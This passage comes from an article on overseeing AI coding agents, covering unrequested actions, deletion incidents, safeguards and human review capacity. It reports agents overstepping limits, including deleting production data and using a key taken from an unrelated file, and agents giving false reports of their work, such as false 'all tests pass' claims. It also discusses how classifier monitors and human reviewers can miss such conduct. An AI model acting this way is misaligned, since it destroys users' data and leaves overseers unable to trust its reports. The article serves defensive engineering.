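| Qu and colleagues | Actions outside the request, including reading secrets | Runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | 5.4–27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues | The same | Completed runs in OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% |
| Ji and colleagues | Changes to the wrong object, or broader than necessary | All runs | 27.0–46.3% |
| Ji and colleagues | The same | Runs in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8% |
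| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | Changes to unrelated files | File-management tasks | up to 21.5% |

We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would go further than a careful one, and when a person rechecked a sample, about a quarter of the flagged runs were acceptable. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are much less capable than the best current models. Many of the actions also do no lasting harm. For example, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports violations in up to 53% of system tasks, but these include installing unrequested packages.

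Comparisons within each study are more useful. Agents running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went beyond the request in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands still completed about as many tasks as the others.

In the study by Ji and colleagues, agents did worst when the instruction was vague about which object to act on. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and went no further than necessary when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Signs of danger barely affected how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or production systems.

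### Why a missing permission beats an instruction

Suppose the shop's agent needs real product data to test the price filter. The developer could add "never delete anything from the database" to the prompt. A safer option is to create a separate database account for the agent:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON products TO agent;
```

This account has read-only access to the product table. If the agent sends `DELETE FROM products`, the database returns a "permission denied" error and deletes nothing.

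The instruction is text that the model weighs along with everything else in its context. It makes a deletion less likely but cannot rule one out, and compaction can remove it. Yue believes this happened to the agent that deleted her email.

A rule may also fail to cover the harmful action. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against destructive Git commands, but a request to Railway is not a Git command. An agent can also break a rule while trying to follow it. Grigorev had asked Claude to remove only duplicates, and Claude apparently thought `terraform destroy` would do that. A database checks the account's permissions on every command, whatever the agent believes the command will do.

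Instructions are still worth writing. Qu and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on 76 scenarios and found that a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do cut the share of runs with unrequested actions from 15.8% to 3.9%. In a larger test with another model and more varied prompts, the share fell by only 2.6 percentage points.

Withholding a permission from an agent doesn't protect a system if the agent can find another key that grants it, as the PocketOS agent did. The shop's agent should therefore run under an account that cannot read the developer's saved keys.

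### What each safeguard would have prevented

The table gives a judgement for each case, based on the published accounts.

| Safeguard | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Container | No, because the app itself used the live database | No, because the job required access to AWS | Yes, if it kept out the key or blocked Railway |
| Narrow credentials | Yes, with access to a development database only | Yes, with a separate AWS account for the new site | Yes, if the key could not delete volumes |
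| Recent backups kept elsewhere | No, but a quick recovery | No, but a quick recovery | No, but little lost data |
| Confirmation by a person | Probably | Only if the request listed what would disappear | Probably |
| Approval by a classifier | Possibly | Doubtful | Possibly |

A container isolates the agent's files and processes from the rest of the computer. It does not protect a remote database if the container holds the database's key and has internet access.

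Narrow credentials would have helped in all three cases, but limiting them by project or environment may not be enough. According to Abdelwahab, ordinary Railway keys can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging. Crane's key was for managing domains, which probably required access to production. Even a key limited to that one project might therefore have been able to delete the volume, unless Railway also limited keys by type of action.

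Backups helped all three companies recover, although they do not prevent deletions. They need to be stored where the credentials that can delete the original data cannot delete them too. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform, and every night a program restores the latest one and checks that it can query the restored database.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier instead of a person to approve or block actions. A classifier might well have stopped the PocketOS agent, since nobody had asked it to delete anything and the key it used came from an unrelated file. Grigorev's case is harder for a classifier to catch, because he had asked for a clean-up and the command looked like one. Qu and colleagues ran their agents with permission checks off, so their results do not show how much a classifier would help.

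A person would have had the same difficulty with `terraform destroy`, as Grigorev did. A useful confirmation has to show the consequences, which Terraform can list in advance:

```
terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan
terraform show cleanup.tfplan
```

In this case, the list would have included the course database. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. In an overnight loop, the agent can run with credentials that do not allow it to carry out the deletion, save the plan, and go on to its next task. The duplicates then use a few more hours of server time, and a person can read the list in the morning.

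## What human reviewers can and cannot check

A developer can easily read one Terraform plan in the morning, but a fleet of agents produces far more to review. Suppose the shop's developer runs 16 agents, and each finishes a pull request every two hours. If each review takes the developer 30 minutes, eight requests arrive every hour and the developer reviews two. After an eight-hour day, 48 requests are waiting, and clearing them would take three more full days even if the agents stopped.

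If *n* agents each finish a request every *T* hours and a review takes *r* hours, keeping up takes

n · r / T

reviewers. Here that is 16 · 0.5 / 2 = 4 people who do nothing else. The table shows what happens if the developer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Arrive per hour | Reviewed per hour | Waiting after 8 hours | Hours of review left |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 | 24 |
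| Requests half the size, 20 minutes each | 16 | 3 | 104 | 35 |
| Requests half the size, 15 minutes each | 16 | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| Requests half the size, 10 minutes each | 16 | 6 | 80 | 13 |
| Four reviewers | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Review one request in four | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four agents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller requests shorten the queue only if halving a request's size cuts its review time by more than half. This could go either way, because errors are easier to spot in a short change but the reviewer has to relearn the surrounding code for each one. Reviewing one request in four clears the queue because the other 48 go into the main code unread.

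A reviewer who can only just keep up with the average rate of requests will still fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly. Under a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and review times, a request waits an average of r · ρ / (1 − ρ) for a single reviewer, where r is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is half an hour with two agents and an hour and a half with three, and with four it grows without limit.

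By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Not all of those agents write code for review.

The developer could also keep up by spending seven and a half minutes on each request, but would miss more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

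### What a pull request leaves out

A reviewer usually sees the changed lines, the agent's summary and the results of continuous integration. The session that produced the change is recorded separately and is often too long to read. A session of 400,000 tokens is about 300,000 words and would take 20 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The agent itself may no longer have much of that record when it writes the summary, because compaction shortens the history it works from. If sub-agents did the work, the orchestrator has only their summaries to draw on when it describes the change.

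Suppose compaction dropped the instruction to leave the parameters of `page_count` unchanged, and the agent then added a parameter. The agent cannot report that this broke an instruction, because it no longer has the instruction. Its description of the change can be accurate and still omit the violation, which is what the reviewer most needed to know.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
| :- | :- |
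| Is the code correct and clear? | The changed lines, for someone who knows the code around them |
| Did the agent weaken a test? | The changes to the test files |
| Do the tests pass on this version? | Continuous integration |
| Does it work with other agents' changes? | A test run on the merged code |
| Is something missing? | The specification, compared with what the program does |
| Did the agent break an instruction given during the session? | The full session log |
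| Did it change anything outside the repository? | The session log and the records of the outside system |

A harness can save the full log even if the agent's context no longer contains it, but someone has to search that log. Only 20% of the developers in the survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

Most reviewers therefore depend heavily on the agent's report. Yang, He and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of such reports, and reviewers can't tell a false "all tests pass" from a true one by reading it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who oversee automated systems tend to become complacent and, when overloaded, to rely on quick judgements. It concludes that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what happens in it. For a pull request, that means getting test results from continuous integration,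 where the agent's wording doesn't affect them.

### How people review agents' work

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. The requests date from 2025 or just before, since they come from the same dataset as Xu and colleagues' study of merge conflicts. About 61% had no recorded review. Only agents reviewed another 23%, and a person helped review the remaining 16%.

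Those figures look less alarming when compared with human work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Open-source maintainers evidently leave many changes without comment, whether an agent or a person wrote them.

The comments themselves differed much more. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human work. Not counting commands to agents and other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one.

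Both counts include remarks as brief as "thanks", so they overstate how much people evaluated the code. But a maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting, which the data would record as no review. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Measures of review time are just as ambiguous. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests merged faster on average than human ones, but requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. Agents may get simpler tasks and respond within minutes, so their requests can need more rounds and still merge sooner.

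Neither these studies nor company figures measure how long people spent reading or how many defects reached users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of code passing a human check does not show how deep the reviews were or whether they changed any decision.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives better evidence that people notice problems that tests miss. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written fixes for real bugs and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which.

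In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human code. Some of the rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem.

The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. The average human fix scored 90% on progress towards something the maintainers would merge, so most of the rejected ones were close. Whether a nearly finished change gets merged seems to depend partly on who reviews it, so one rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. The study also cannot show how many faults the maintainers missed.

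Several features of the study limit what it implies about current agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a rejection. The maintainers had no continuous integration, though they knew the fixes had passed tests. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about reviewing a change of 2,000 lines.

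Rejections also lengthen the queue. If half of the shop's requests need one revision, and the second review takes as long as the first, the eight requests that arrive each hour require 12 reviews. The shop would then need six reviewers instead of four to keep up, unless the revisions also slow the agents down.

### Losing track of the code

METR's maintainers could judge the fixes because they knew their projects well. A developer who accepts agents' code for months may lose that knowledge. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) uses Storey's term "cognitive debt" to mean that developers who accept code they did not write lose their understanding of a system faster than they rebuild it.

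The paper tests a possible remedy, a graph in the code editor that shows which part of the project an agent is working on and how that part relates to the rest. Participants who used the graph reported higher mental demand but lower effort. They could follow the agent's work but still wanted to see the changed lines and the tests before trusting it. The study was too short to measure whether the graph preserved participants' understanding over time.

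Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, describes how developers who once spent most of their effort building now spend it comparing alternatives that all look correct, and often switch between prompting and reviewing. Agents speed up the writing, but human review capacity stays the same, so at some point reviewing the output of another request takes more time than the agent saved by writing it.

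The argument is sound, and the queue above is an example of it. But its evidence is eight sources from summer 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. They show what developers complain about but don't measure how common the problem is or how much time developers lose to it.

There is therefore little direct evidence of lost understanding, though a team could collect its own. Once a month, each developer could predict what the program will do in five cases that involve agent-written code, and then run them. For the shop, one case might be what a customer sees on page 3 after filtering the products down to 21. If the predictions got worse over several months, the team would have an early warning.

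### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

Agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. In its November report, OpenAI still calls people a core part of the research loop. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some researchers said agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

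Infobae also reports that each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, or about 46 hours of work. Someone who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of it, such as watching a training run, may need less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct, so code that looks finished may need more than ten minutes.

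Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, also finds that humans remain involved as parts of AI research become automated. According to the report's figures, as given in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated just 11.9% of pull requests entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. In the other 88%, a person had to steer the agent or contribute to the change.

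The 88% measures how often someone had to help the agent along the way, not how often changes were reviewed. People at Google DeepMind check every change before release, including the fully delegated ones. Helping the agent probably makes review easier, because a person who steered it knows some of what happened in the session, while nobody has that knowledge after an overnight loop.

Neither company's figures show how many errors its reviewers catch, so they cannot tell another team how much checking is enough.

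### Getting more from each review

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes that checking a change should take less effort than accepting it uncritically. It cites evidence that people engage more when checking is easy or when the consequences of an error are obvious, but nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that can work for hours.

Reviewers can make checking easier by starting with the specification and the tests. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing the agent while configuring it and planning the work, before there was any code to read. For the shop's printable catalogue, a developer can check and approve the line "21 products take three pages" in seconds. Finding a page-count mistake in the finished code could take most of a 30-minute review.

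METR's maintainers rejected many fixes that passed the tests, so reading only the tests isn't enough for important changes. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) says that unit tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise, and suggests that agents provide whatever evidence makes each change easy to check.

For a rewrite, that evidence can be a comparison with the old program. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a team that rebuilt STAR, a program that matches genetic sequences to their place in a genome. The team ran both versions on 10,000 short sequences from yeast. In one of two modes, the results agreed 99.815% of the time, leaving fewer than 20 disagreements. A biologist could examine those far faster than they could read the new program's thousands of lines of code.

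A new feature has no old version to compare with, but the harness can run a few examples. For the discount codes, the top of the pull request might look like this:

```
Area: checkout (high risk)
Acceptance tests changed: none
Tests on merged code: 212 passed
3 mugs at $3.33, 10% off: charged $8.99, email shows $8.99
2 codes on one order: second code refused
Not settled by the request: refunds use the discounted total
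```

A script should fill in the first three lines from Git and continuous integration and run the two examples itself, so that neither the lines nor the results depend on the agent's report. The developer can then see at once that the shop refuses a second code and decide whether that is right. The last line has to come from the agent and may be incomplete.

### Choosing what to review

If the developer can review only 16 of the day's 64 requests and picks them at random, they will find about a quarter of the bad ones at best. They should find more by picking the riskiest requests. In the survey, 50% of developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, while 38% relied on automated tests or continuous integration.

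The risk label should come from a rule about which files and data a change touches, since an agent that misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk. Such rules miss some dangerous changes. For example, the function that updated many prices at once looked harmless by itself and became a problem only when another agent added the cache.

The developer should therefore reserve some reviews for requests that the rule classifies as safe. Suppose 12 requests a day are high-risk, and the other four reviews go to a random sample of the remaining 52. After 20 working days, the developer has checked 80 supposedly safe changes. Finding no serious faults in them would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, or about two bad changes a day.

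The developer should first review changes that other work depends on, such as `order_total`, and agents should not build on them until someone has checked them. If the developer instead starts with the oldest request, the last of the 48 waits three working days, during which its agent could build 12 more tasks on top of it. Cuadron and Gupta found that an undetected mistake roughly doubled how often the next request failed. Even a quick check can help, since a single message that something was wrong raised the number of chains that agents completed.

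Model reviewers can take over some of the load, but in the same study they did little better than guessing. For changes that need human judgement, the remaining option is to run fewer agents, or to let the harness start a task only when few others are unfinished or unreviewed:

```
before starting a task:
    if 8 or more tasks are in progress or awaiting review: wait
```

The limit has to include tasks in progress, because otherwise all 16 agents could start at once and finish together. If the developer reviews steadily, a finished request has at most seven others ahead of it and waits no more than three and a half hours. The 16 agents then finish only about two requests an hour, the same as four agents would. Little is lost, because any additional requests would only have waited for review, and idle agents use no tokens. A finished request that waits for days also becomes more likely to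 conflict with newer code, as happened to Dex's six-hour refactoring.
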